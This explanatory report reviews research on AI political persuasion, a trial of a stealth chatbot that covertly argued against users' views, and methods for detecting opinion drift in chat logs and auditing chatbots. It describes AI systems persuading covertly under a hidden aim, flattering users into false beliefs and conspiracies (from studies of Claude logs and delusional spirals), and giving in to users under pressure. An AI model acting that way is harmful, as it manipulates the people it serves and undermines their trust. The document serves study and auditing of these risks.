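The experts then got a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments. With the tool, they tied with the AI, but only when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths. In the last experiment, the AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to give their own money to Save the Children.

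The donations make it hard to dismiss these effects as people giving the answers they think researchers want. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on both what people did and the opinions they stated.

It is less certain that conversation makes AI more persuasive. Argyle et al. (2025) found that AI messages changed attitudes, but that tailoring them to the reader or letting people talk with the AI added little to a single generic message. That doesn't fit easily with the 41% gain in the *Science* paper. If Argyle and colleagues are right, a good leaflet might have most of the effect of a conversation with an AI.

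Participants in both the *Science* and *Nature* studies knew they were talking to an AI, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The studies therefore measured how far an AI can sway people who have agreed to give it several minutes of attention, but didn't test what happens when the AI has to work its arguments into a conversation about something else.

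### How long the effects last

In the first of the *Science* experiments, the researchers contacted people again a month later, and 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Rand gave AFP rounder figures of about half for Britain and a third for the US. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on tuition for undocumented immigrants, more than half of the effect remained after five weeks.

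An effect of 10 points would therefore shrink to about 4 after a month. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, about 1.6 points would be left after two months (10 × 0.4 × 0.4), though effects may fade fastest at first. Even 4 points is a lot for a nine-minute conversation. But if a campaign persuades someone in July, little of that effect may remain in November unless the campaign talks to them again.

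The direction of the change may matter too. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The AI made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident. In the *Nature* study, though, chatbots did strengthen support for a candidate people already preferred. The studies measured different things, and someone can support a candidate more strongly without becoming more confident in their opinions about housing.

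### Eight weeks with a stealthy chatbot

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something much closer to covert persuasion in ordinary use. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- The stealth group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy naturally came up, it argued against the view the person already held, without announcing that it was doing so.
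- The control group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The overt group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one overt conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

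Kalla registered his plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient outcome afterwards. He concludes that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a conversation meant to persuade them. He has also found evidence that AI can persuade people, as a co-author of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, in which newer models outperformed campaign ads.

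The abstract gives no confidence interval for the stealth effect, but the size of the trial allows a rough one. If the three groups were equal, each had about 1,053 people. Chance would then make the difference between two groups uncertain by about

1.96 × √(2 ÷ 1,053) ≈ 0.085 SD

in either direction. The true effect could plausibly be anything from −0.05 to 0.12 SD. (Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow this range, and people dropping out would widen it.) So the trial probably can't tell a very small effect from none. It does make an effect anywhere near the overt one very unlikely, since even the top of the range is only a third of 0.36.

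### Why the stealth effect was so small

The stealth chatbot could try to change someone's opinion of the policy only when a relevant topic came up. Someone who spent eight weeks asking for recipes and help with spreadsheets may never have raised one, but their unchanged opinion still counts toward the average. The abstract doesn't report how often the policy came up, and the interpretation of the result depends heavily on that.

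The table shows how far the chatbot must have moved people who raised the policy, on average, to produce an overall effect of 0.034 SD, assuming it had no effect on everyone else.

| Share of users who raised the policy | Average effect on those users |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 SD |
| 50% | 0.068 SD |
| 25% | 0.14 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD |

In the bottom row, the stealth chatbot was almost as persuasive as an overt conversation whenever users brought up the subject, which would suggest that covert persuasion is dangerous to the minority who do. In the top row, it had plenty of chances and hardly persuaded anyone, which would suggest that covert persuasion barely works.

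Covert AI persuasion probably has a modest effect on a modest share of users. A chatbot that has to stay inconspicuous can't use the long, dense arguments that let the AI beat champion debaters. For example, 25 factual claims would stand out in a reply to someone who asked for help with a budget.

Fading could also have shrunk the stealth effect. Someone who discussed the policy in the first week had seven more weeks to return to their earlier view, while the overt conversation came at the end. But fading can't easily explain the whole gap. If 40% of the overt effect remained after a month, that would still be about 0.14 SD, four times the stealth effect.

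The stealth and overt groups differed in whether the chatbot announced its purpose, how long it spent on the policy, and whether the user had any interest in discussing it, so the trial doesn't show that hiding an aim makes a chatbot less persuasive. In the UK experiment that revealed a chatbot's aim to some participants, those who knew it changed their views about half as much. Hiding the aim can therefore help within a conversation, though a chatbot that waits for a chance to raise the policy rarely gets to discuss it.

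### The minimal-effects view

Political scientists had reason to expect a small effect long before chatbots. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of the effect of this contact on whom Americans vote for in a general election was zero. Contact did have an effect when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had worked hard to identify persuadable voters. Contact long before election day could also have an effect, but it faded.

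Ads do little better. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites an estimate that campaign ads move vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes the 3.9-point shift in the *Nature* result as roughly four times the average effect of political ads, but that can still be a small effect because the average ad does so little.

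In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that generative AI would have limited effects on misinformation because how much of it people consume depends more on demand than on supply. Simon's 2026 essay applies similar reasoning to persuasion. He accepts that the models are persuasive, but calls this the "easy" part. He considers it harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. Rand, whose own experiments found large effects, also says it is hard to get people to engage with a chatbot.

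Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. With $1 million, a campaign could persuade 10,000 people the traditional way or about 13,000 to 21,000 with AI. The saving is useful but limited, because even though an AI can hold thousands of conversations at once at little cost, getting people to talk to it is still expensive.

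Campaigns that tried AI outreach ran into this problem. In 2024, an Ohio candidate used an AI system that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. Nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing that the caller was an AI volunteer, according to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't*.

Text messages did somewhat better in 2026. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. Even if everyone who replied moved by 10 points, the average shift across all the voters targeted would be

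0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points.

Someone in the business can find the same numbers more impressive. Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political trains chatbots for Democratic campaigns, told CBS News that the firm had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations with voters. He was struck that people engaged at all. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* adds that most states don't require campaigns to tell voters they are texting with an AI. Campaigns in those states can therefore hide the AI's role, but hiding it doesn't help them persuade voters who ignore the texts.

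Tadepalli also argues that experiments are "easy-mode persuasion" because people who volunteer to discuss an issue with a chatbot may not hold their views very strongly, and because they trust the AI by default. Outside an experiment, someone else may be warning them not to trust it, as in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment with partisan warnings.

### What happened in the 2026 midterms

*Not the AI election* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that the flood of AI misinformation many people expected to distort the 2024 US election never came. The November 2026 midterms were a better test because campaigns used AI far more. Spending on AI-generated ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising.

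More than 90% of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In Michigan, the Republican Mike Rogers released an AI-generated ad that showed his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, inside a Trojan horse labeled "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM", but El-Sayed won. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) quotes the Democratic strategist Basil Smikle, who thought the ads failed partly because they were often absurd. One voter remembered thinking that an ad was "so clearly fake" but couldn't recall what it was about.

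Tadepalli also argues that if AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, because they ran most of the AI ads. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

Foreign governments don't seem to have done better. Graphika, a social network analysis firm, found that three China-linked groups of accounts active on X before the vote drew attention mostly from within their own circles, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far campaigns spread, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

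All this is evidence against the idea that AI can easily swing elections. If campaigns could reliably move large numbers of voters by 10 points, someone would probably have done it by now, and it would be hard to miss. But the same evidence is weak when applied to covert persuasion by a chatbot.

Viewers of an AI-generated ad still know that a campaign wants their vote, and in this case many could also tell that the pictures were fake. The ads' failure is therefore better evidence about bad ads than about long conversations with a seemingly neutral adviser.

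Election results also can't show what would have happened without the ads, which may have slightly narrowed or widened the Republicans' loss. A half-point benefit would be undetectable in a four-point polling error, which can have many causes. The polling argument also assumes that the ads worked too late to show up in the polls. If they changed minds in September, the October polls would already have included those voters, and the ads would not have made the result differ from the polls.

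Another problem is that researchers study only the covert operations that somebody caught, and clumsy ones are probably easier to catch. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told CNA that some attempts to influence the midterms may have gone unnoticed, and that the people they targeted have a reason to keep quiet. His warning is fair, but it isn't evidence that successful operations exist.

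### When users raise the subject themselves

Kalla's trial avoids most of these problems because random assignment gives it a proper comparison group. Its main limit is that it covered one economic policy over eight weeks.

People approach some subjects differently from economic policy. Someone deciding whether to invest their savings may ask a chatbot about it several times in a week, and someone shopping for a book asks for recommendations. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, choosing a book was the whole purpose of the conversation, so the chatbot could try to influence the choice from the start. Covert persuasion should work best where users come for advice and are ready to act on it.

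Some voters use chatbots this way too. During the midterms, Princeton researchers had people in five states with competitive Senate races send political questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. Some questions named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom to vote for. ChatGPT named a better match in only 2 of 576 answers before the election, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026).

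About a week after the election, ChatGPT picked candidates in 34 of 616 answers, mostly Democrats. It had also stopped citing Democracy Works, the official source of voting information, which it had cited for 78% of such questions before the vote. The researchers had put the questions in the past tense by then, which may explain some of the change. ChatGPT's reluctance to pick candidates before the vote seems to have protected users who asked for advice, but an operator with a hidden aim would have no reason to build in such reluctance.

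A slant across many subjects would also have more chances to influence people than a slant on a single policy. The Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute asked language models to improve people's posts about contested topics. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* reports that the models shifted the positions in the posts, even when told to preserve the meaning. Models from different companies tended to shift the posts in similar directions, for example toward gun control and against the death penalty.

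A rewriting tool avoids the problem that limited Kalla's chatbot, because anyone who uses it on a political post has already raised the subject. The researchers then simulated how such changes would spread, using real network data from X and Facebook, and found that small shifts could gradually move opinion across a community. The simulation can't settle the disagreement, because its results depend on assumptions about how much people adjust to what they read, and the minimal-effects view holds that they adjust very little. It does show why measuring the average effect on individual users might miss part of the influence, since other people read what those users post.

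### One percentage point among ten million people

Even if Kalla's estimate is exactly right, it may describe a lot of people. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot that pushes a policy in the way his did, and it moves their answers by one percentage point:

10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 people.

A sceptic can question the one-point effect, because with about 1,053 people in each group, an estimate on a two-way question is uncertain by roughly 4 percentage points in either direction. Multiplying by 10 million doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the number of people moved could be several hundred thousand or zero, and the chatbot could even have pushed some people the other way.

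The multiplication also assumes that everyone could be converted. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever view each person held, so it pushed supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other. A company or campaign would want to push everyone in the same direction. If half of its users already agreed, only 5 million would be left to convert, and the same one-point effect would convert 50,000 of them.

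Those 50,000 people would have changed their answer to a question about one policy. Few people choose a candidate based on one policy alone, and some of the 50,000 would change back before they voted. Even if all of them switched their vote in an electorate of 100 million, the gap between the candidates would change by 100,000 votes, or 0.1 percentage points, since each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. That would affect the result only in a very close race.

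These answers greatly reduce the number, but they don't remove the concern. Campaigns pay for ads with effects of about the same size because a small advantage is sometimes enough. Persuading 50,000 voters would cost a campaign $5 million at $100 each, or $2.4 million at $48 each. Most of that money goes toward reaching people. A company that runs a popular chatbot already reaches them, and could try to persuade them by adding a paragraph to a system prompt.

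A company that owns a chatbot can therefore get people's attention much more easily than a campaign sending unwanted texts. Kalla's trial suggests that the company would still struggle to change its users' opinions about a policy they rarely discuss. But it could choose a subject they discuss more often and try to persuade them for longer than eight weeks.

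## Looking for changes of opinion in chatbot logs

A company that runs a popular chatbot has a record of what people say to it. If the chatbot gradually moves its users toward one side of an issue, this could show up in the record even if none of them noticed. Stance drift is a change in the position a user expresses over one or more conversations.

No published study seems to have measured how users' opinions change in real chatbot logs and tested whether they move toward the chatbot's position. The closest is a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which looked for conversations that put users' beliefs, values or decisions at risk. Severe cases were rare, and users often seemed to like those conversations.

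### How the measurement would work

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot is turning its users against rent control. They first find conversations about rent control. A language model then labels the position in each user message as for (+1), undecided (0) or against (−1), and labels the chatbot's replies in the same way. For each user,

drift = (last position − first position) × chatbot's direction.

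A user who starts in favor and ends undecided, while the chatbot argues against, scores (0 − 1) × (−1) = +1. A positive score means the user moved toward the chatbot's position, so an average clearly above zero would suggest that users are following it.

The number of opinion changes a study finds depends on what it counts as a change. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) counts anyone who goes from agreeing to being unsure as having changed their opinion. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) separates a switch to the other side from a shift of any size toward the AI's position. Only the shift measure includes people who already agreed with the AI and came to agree more strongly.

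*BeliefShift* (2026) uses "drift" more narrowly, to mean changes of opinion caused by a model's repeated nudging rather than by new evidence. The distinction matters for deciding whether anyone did something wrong, but it is hard to make from a transcript. For example, a chatbot that mentions only the studies critical of rent control is both supplying evidence and nudging the user.

### Public and private logs

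Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat, the best-known public collection of chatbot logs, by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations. Each conversation comes with a time, a rough location and a scrambled version of the user's internet address, which lets researchers link conversations from the same address without seeing it.

IP addresses are a weak way to link a person's conversations. After some filtering, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, had 2,522,330 WildChat conversations from 1,830,631 addresses, or about 1.4 per address in more than two years. Addresses also don't match people one to one, since a household can share one and a phone can have several.

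LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations that people had with 25 models between April and August 2023, mostly on a website for comparing chatbots. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probe the models, so someone who types a political opinion may only want to see how the model reacts.

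In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) searched for political content in both collections and in ShareChat, a set of conversations users had made public through share links. Language models labeled the user messages. The last column below is the product of the other three.

| Collection | Conversations | Political | Political ones in which the user takes a position | Conversations with a position |
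|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 3,176,122 | 3.3% | 8.2% | about 8,600 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 991,075 | 3.9% | 10.6% | about 4,100 |
| ShareChat | 129,337 | 18.7% | 27.8% | about 6,700 |

People take a political position in fewer than 20,000 of the 4.3 million conversations, and those positions cover every subject from taxes to foreign wars. Measuring a change of opinion requires at least two statements from the same person on the same issue, which must be much rarer. Almost two thirds of the political messages were requests for information or an explanation, and most of the rest were requests for help with writing or documents.

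Companies have far more data and can link conversations through user accounts, but outsiders can rarely check their findings. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* first used logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, then added WildChat because the Copilot data can't be released.

Companies also have to protect users' privacy. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, in which language models read and label the conversations, then group similar ones and summarize each group. Researchers see the counts and summaries but not what any particular person wrote.

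### Risky conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio on 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from one week in December 2025. The team came from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone worse off:

- The user could come to believe something false, for example because Claude confirms that the neighbors are spying on them.
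- The user could adopt moral judgments that aren't really theirs, for example by letting Claude decide whether their partner is a bad person.
- The user could act against their own values, for example by sending a breakup message that Claude wrote.

A small model first discarded conversations that were unlikely to matter, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the risk of each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. If it rated a risk moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

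| Kind of harm | Severe risk | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Borrowed moral judgments | 0.01% to 0.1% | none found |
| Actions against the user's values | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

The middle column says only that a conversation could have done harm. About 1,140 conversations carried a severe risk of false beliefs. The last column is the evidence of harm that occurred, in about 720 conversations for false beliefs and 270 for actions. (The 720 aren't a subset of the 1,140, because the search for signs of harm included moderate risks.)

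For false beliefs, a severe rating depends mainly on what Claude said and on whether the user pushed back. A user can let a claim pass without believing it, so the ratings don't establish that the user's "autonomous judgment is fundamentally compromised", which is how Anthropic's summary describes severe cases.

The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development. The figure was about 5% for society and culture, which probably includes much of the political talk.

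When users were at risk of false beliefs, Claude had usually agreed too readily with something they already suspected, and had rarely made something up outright. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. In one group of about 50 cases, people came to believe in elaborate conspiracies, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most of them showed no regret.

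This is some of the best evidence from ordinary use that a chatbot can affect people who don't realize anything has gone wrong. Nobody had instructed Claude to promote these beliefs, and they came mostly from the users, so this isn't evidence of a hidden aim like the one Shen and colleagues gave their chatbot.

### How far to trust the rates

To check the ratings, a person labeled 50 conversations on seven scales, for 350 labels in all. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same label 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

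The small model that did the first screening also missed about 12% of conversations with a moderate or severe risk of harm. Correcting for this would raise the rates by roughly an eighth.

Sharma and colleagues say their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people often don't realize they have been misled, or never return to the chatbot to say so. That is plausible if the system raised few false alarms. But a false alarm in only one conversation in 10,000 would produce 150 spurious cases, more than half of the 270 in which people seemed to have acted against their values. The researchers checked this part of the system on only a handful of real examples, and had none for borrowed moral judgments.

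The checks also used conversations that users had chosen to rate. Similarly, in earlier work on emotional conversations, Anthropic checked its labels on conversations that users had agreed to share. This protects privacy, but the error rate could be different for users who did not rate or share their conversations.

### What users thought, and how the rates changed

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than average.

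The ratings were again better than average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, but much worse than average when a user seemed to have acted against their own values. The researchers' explanation is that people often regretted those actions, whereas people who had adopted a false belief didn't know it was false.

The ratings don't prove that people prefer being misled, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who rate answers may differ from those who don't. But if people had noticed these risks and disliked them, the ratings should have been lower.

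The researchers also checked whether Anthropic's own training might reward harmful answers, as training on ratings did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. They tested one of the company's preference models, which score possible answers during training, on 360 invented conversations that invited harmful answers. Picking the answers it scored highest didn't make harmful ones much more or less common. The model's training to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers may have offset some of the effect of raw ratings, but it didn't remove the problem.

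Risky conversations became more common in the rated data over that year but stayed below 10%. The sharpest rise came around June 2025, shortly after Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were released. A change in subject matter can't explain the whole increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects.

It is still unclear whether the new models caused the increase, which took months, while a new model arrives all at once. As models make fewer basic mistakes, people may also give fewer ratings about those mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the remaining ratings.

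### Long records from people who were harmed

Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't follow anyone from one week to the next. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) could do so in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, because 19 users or their families donated the users' chat histories, which contain 391,562 messages in total. All 19 users had suffered psychological harm that they or their families connected with a chatbot.

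A language model marked 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and more than 80% of the chatbots' messages as showing signs of flattery or excessive agreement. Its agreement with human readers scored 0.57, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The human readers agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.61, which means much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts.

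These records show in detail how a spiral can develop. But the researchers kept only histories that contained delusions, so the records can't establish how common spirals are or whether the flattery caused them. Chatbots may flatter nearly as much in long conversations that end well.

### How classifier errors look like changed minds

Real changes of opinion are probably small, so errors in labeling can easily hide or imitate them. Imagine a classifier that labels each statement as for or against a policy and is right 80% of the time. It reads two statements from a user whose opinion never changes. If its errors are independent, it will report a switch whenever it gets exactly one of the two wrong:

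(0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.32.

So 32% of the people who never changed their minds will seem to have done so.

| Classifier accuracy | Unchanged users who seem to switch |
|---|---|
| 80% | 32% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2% |

Now suppose that 5% of users really do switch. The classifier reports a real switch if it gets both statements right or both wrong, which happens 68% of the time. The total share of apparent switches is then

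(0.05 × 0.68) + (0.95 × 0.32) ≈ 33.8%.

Among 1,000 users, the real changes raise the count from 320 to 338, and only 34 of those 338 people changed their minds.

Researchers can subtract the expected errors if they know the accuracy precisely. An accuracy of 80% measured on 350 statements has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the true accuracy is 76%, 36.5% of users whose opinions stayed the same will seem to have switched. Researchers who assume 80% will then conclude that about 12% of users changed their minds when none did.

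It may seem that such errors would at least cancel out, since they make some people appear to move toward the chatbot and others away from it. That depends on how researchers make the comparison. Take 1,000 users whose opinions never change, 700 of whom agree with the chatbot. With 80% accuracy, the classifier's first reading puts 380 people on the opposing side, and 140 of them are there by mistake. On the second reading, 160 people seem to have come over to the chatbot's side and another 160 seem to have left it. As percentages of where people appeared to start, the two look very different:

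moved toward the chatbot: 160 ÷ 380 ≈ 42%

moved away from it: 160 ÷ 620 ≈ 26%

A study that reported these percentages would seem to show persuasion. Researchers can avoid this particular mistake by comparing the raw numbers, or the average position before and after.

In Zu's study, the model and human readers agreed 85% of the time on whether a message was political but only 61% of the time on its exact topic, so assuming an accuracy of 80% isn't pessimistic. For ideology, Zu reports the agreement between two models (correlations of 0.71 to 0.75), but they could both make the same mistakes.

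A classifier's errors also aren't independent in practice. If it misreads someone's sarcasm the same way twice, it will produce fewer false switches than the table shows. A worse problem is that a classifier given the chatbot's replies along with the user's messages may attribute the chatbot's opinion to a user who only answered "interesting". Labeling the user's messages on their own would help, though short ones can be impossible to understand without context.

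### When the chatbot follows the user

Even perfect labels wouldn't show who influenced whom. If the user and the chatbot gradually come to agree in a log, the chatbot may have given in to the user.

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested how quickly 17 models give in when a user keeps pressing a view, and found that giving in was still common. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that when researchers stored typically Republican or Democratic statements in ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions, it adjusted its answers to fit those politics, even on questions unrelated to the statements. A conservative user of such a chatbot would see conservative-sounding answers and might then express conservative views, even though the chatbot hadn't changed the user's opinions.

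Researchers could use the order of turns to help tell persuasion from flattery. It suggests persuasion if the chatbot's position in one turn predicts the user's next position, after allowing for what the user had already said, and flattery if the user's position predicts the chatbot's next reply. Both can happen in the same conversation, as when users came to Claude with a suspicion and left certain of it, perhaps partly because of Claude's replies.

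Agreement can also be insincere. People type "you're right" to end an argument, to be polite or to get on with a task. Others take a position because they are preparing for a debate or writing a character.

### When people ask, and whether they come back

People often bring up politics because something has happened. Zu compared American WildChat users just before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. After the call, those who discussed politics were more likely to state an opinion, and their language was more emotional and more extreme. Users in other countries showed no comparable change.

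Someone who compared October's conversations with November's, without thinking of the election, might have blamed the chatbot. (Zu's result has a weakness of its own. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* leaves out WildChat data from September 2024 onward because of huge spikes in traffic that didn't look like ordinary conversation.)

People who dislike a chatbot's answers may also stop using it. Suppose that 500 of its users agree with it on some issue and 500 disagree, and nobody changes their mind. If 80% of those who agree are still using it a month later, but only 50% of those who disagree, the share who agree rises from 50% to

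400 ÷ (400 + 250) ≈ 62%.

Following the same people would remove this illusion, but the results would leave out those who quit, who may have been the hardest to persuade.

### Partial remedies

Companies change their models on dates that users don't choose, so researchers can compare users' messages before and after a change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) makes this comparison in WildChat and finds that the ideas in users' messages became less diverse around the release of new versions of GPT. This is a change in what people talk about, and it doesn't show that anyone changed their opinion. The comparison is stronger with a group whose model stayed the same, much as Zu used people outside the US for comparison.

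The changes to Grok's system prompt in July 2025 would be a good case to study, because journalists have already shown the direction in which its answers shifted. ShareChat includes Grok conversations and runs until October 2025. But it contains only conversations that people chose to make public, and people who share an answer because it is outrageous aren't typical users.

Researchers can also test their methods on conversations where they know what people thought. Shen and colleagues gave a language model each participant's initial rating and the full transcript, and asked it to predict the final rating. Comparing the predictions with people's real answers shows how much of a change is visible in the text. The dataset in *Talk2AI* (2026), which follows people through repeated persuasive conversations, could support the same test over a longer period. Ordinary logs are harder to analyze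 because they include no initial rating and many users never argue about the issue.

The most useful addition would be to ask users their opinions directly. In *The AI's Poker Face*, people in the control group, who didn't talk to a chatbot, answered the same question twice, and their answers correlated at 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. No classifier of chat messages comes close to that. Every few months, a company could ask a small sample of willing users a short question about an issue and compare their answers with what its chatbot had told them. This would show whether their opinions had changed, though only random assignment can reliably separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in their lives.

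## Auditing chatbots with simulated users

Only the company that runs a chatbot can search all its logs, but anyone can start a conversation with it. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers pose as users, usually with scripted or simulated accounts, and record how the system responds. Logs of real conversations are hard to interpret because users and chatbots influence each other. Auditors largely avoid this problem by controlling the user's side of the conversation.

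Audits have found chatbots recommending parties that didn't match voters' views, and choosing different sources depending on what they remember about a user. An audit alone can't show whether any of this changes people's minds.

### From housing tests to fake accounts

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how to audit a system with simulated users. One of its examples is SABRE, a flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960. People using it tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so American chose sorting rules that favored its own flights. Travel agents and competitors noticed that the top result was often a longer and more expensive American flight. American's president told Congress that the company had built the system to favor its own flights.

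American Airlines was caught because its manipulation became crude. Sandvig and colleagues also describe a subtler case, in which Google's search engine listed the company's own health pages first. Someone looking up a symptom might have been as satisfied with those pages as with the Mayo Clinic's, and so might have had no reason to complain.

The method comes from tests for discrimination. In the 1970s, the US housing department developed audits to detect racial discrimination by landlords. Later, researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. One rejection doesn't prove discrimination, but a difference in rejection rates between the names across many applications is hard to explain without it. A sock-puppet audit uses computer programs in place of the applicants.

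Sandvig and colleagues thought paying real people to play the users was more promising, mainly because programs that impersonate users might break US computer crime law.

### What simulated viewers showed about YouTube

Before chatbots, researchers used bots to test whether YouTube's recommendations draw people toward extreme videos. Some bots that only followed the recommendations received ideologically slanted ones. But Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, point out that this doesn't show the recommendations made anyone's viewing more extreme, because the same person might have picked even more extreme videos without them.

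The researchers took the viewing histories of 125 real people, 93 of whom watched a lot of far-right content. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content, so YouTube's recommendations seem to have moderated their viewing.

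A chatbot audit needs a similar comparison, because a slanted answer matters less if the user would otherwise have read something more slanted. Such comparisons also depend on the platform's cooperation. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that YouTube no longer offers the data access that made many of these audits possible.

### How to audit a chatbot

Suppose researchers suspect that a chatbot recommends a certain credit card more often to people with money worries. They could test this in five steps:

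1. Write two user profiles that are identical except that one mentions trouble paying bills.
2. Assign the profiles at random to accounts, internet addresses and times of day, so that none of these can explain a difference.
3. Hold the same conversation many times with each profile, starting a new session each time.
4. Score the replies without knowing which profile received them. Does the chatbot recommend the card, leave out cheaper options, press the user to decide, or fail to disclose that it is promoting something?
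5. Compare the scores between profiles, then repeat the audit on later dates and with new versions of the model.

The user's side can follow a script, or a language model can play the user. A script keeps every conversation comparable but doesn't allow for unexpected questions. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) has a model play people, each with a given age, city, race, education and one of nine political types.

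It helps to include a user trait that shouldn't affect the answers. In an experiment on chatbot memory, Hagar (*From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, 2026) told models that "the user keeps a houseplant on their desk". If this had changed the answers as much as a political fact did, the effect would have come from having any memory of the user, whatever its content.

Another language model usually scores the chatbot's messages, so researchers have to check its scores against human judgments. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o agreed with human readers 84% of the time on whether a message was an attempt to persuade. It was much worse at grading how strong the attempt was, and on a 100-point scale it gave certain scores, such as 85, far too often. Yes-or-no questions are therefore more reliable. Omissions are probably the hardest to score, because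 scoring them requires knowing what a complete answer would have included.

Now suppose the researchers hold 500 conversations with each profile. The chatbot recommends the card in 150 conversations with the first profile (30%) and 190 with the second (38%), a difference of 8 percentage points. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 500 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.059.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 2 to 14 points. The chatbot probably treats the two profiles differently, but the gap could be small or large. With only 100 conversations per profile, the interval would run from about −5 to 21, and the researchers couldn't tell whether there was a difference.

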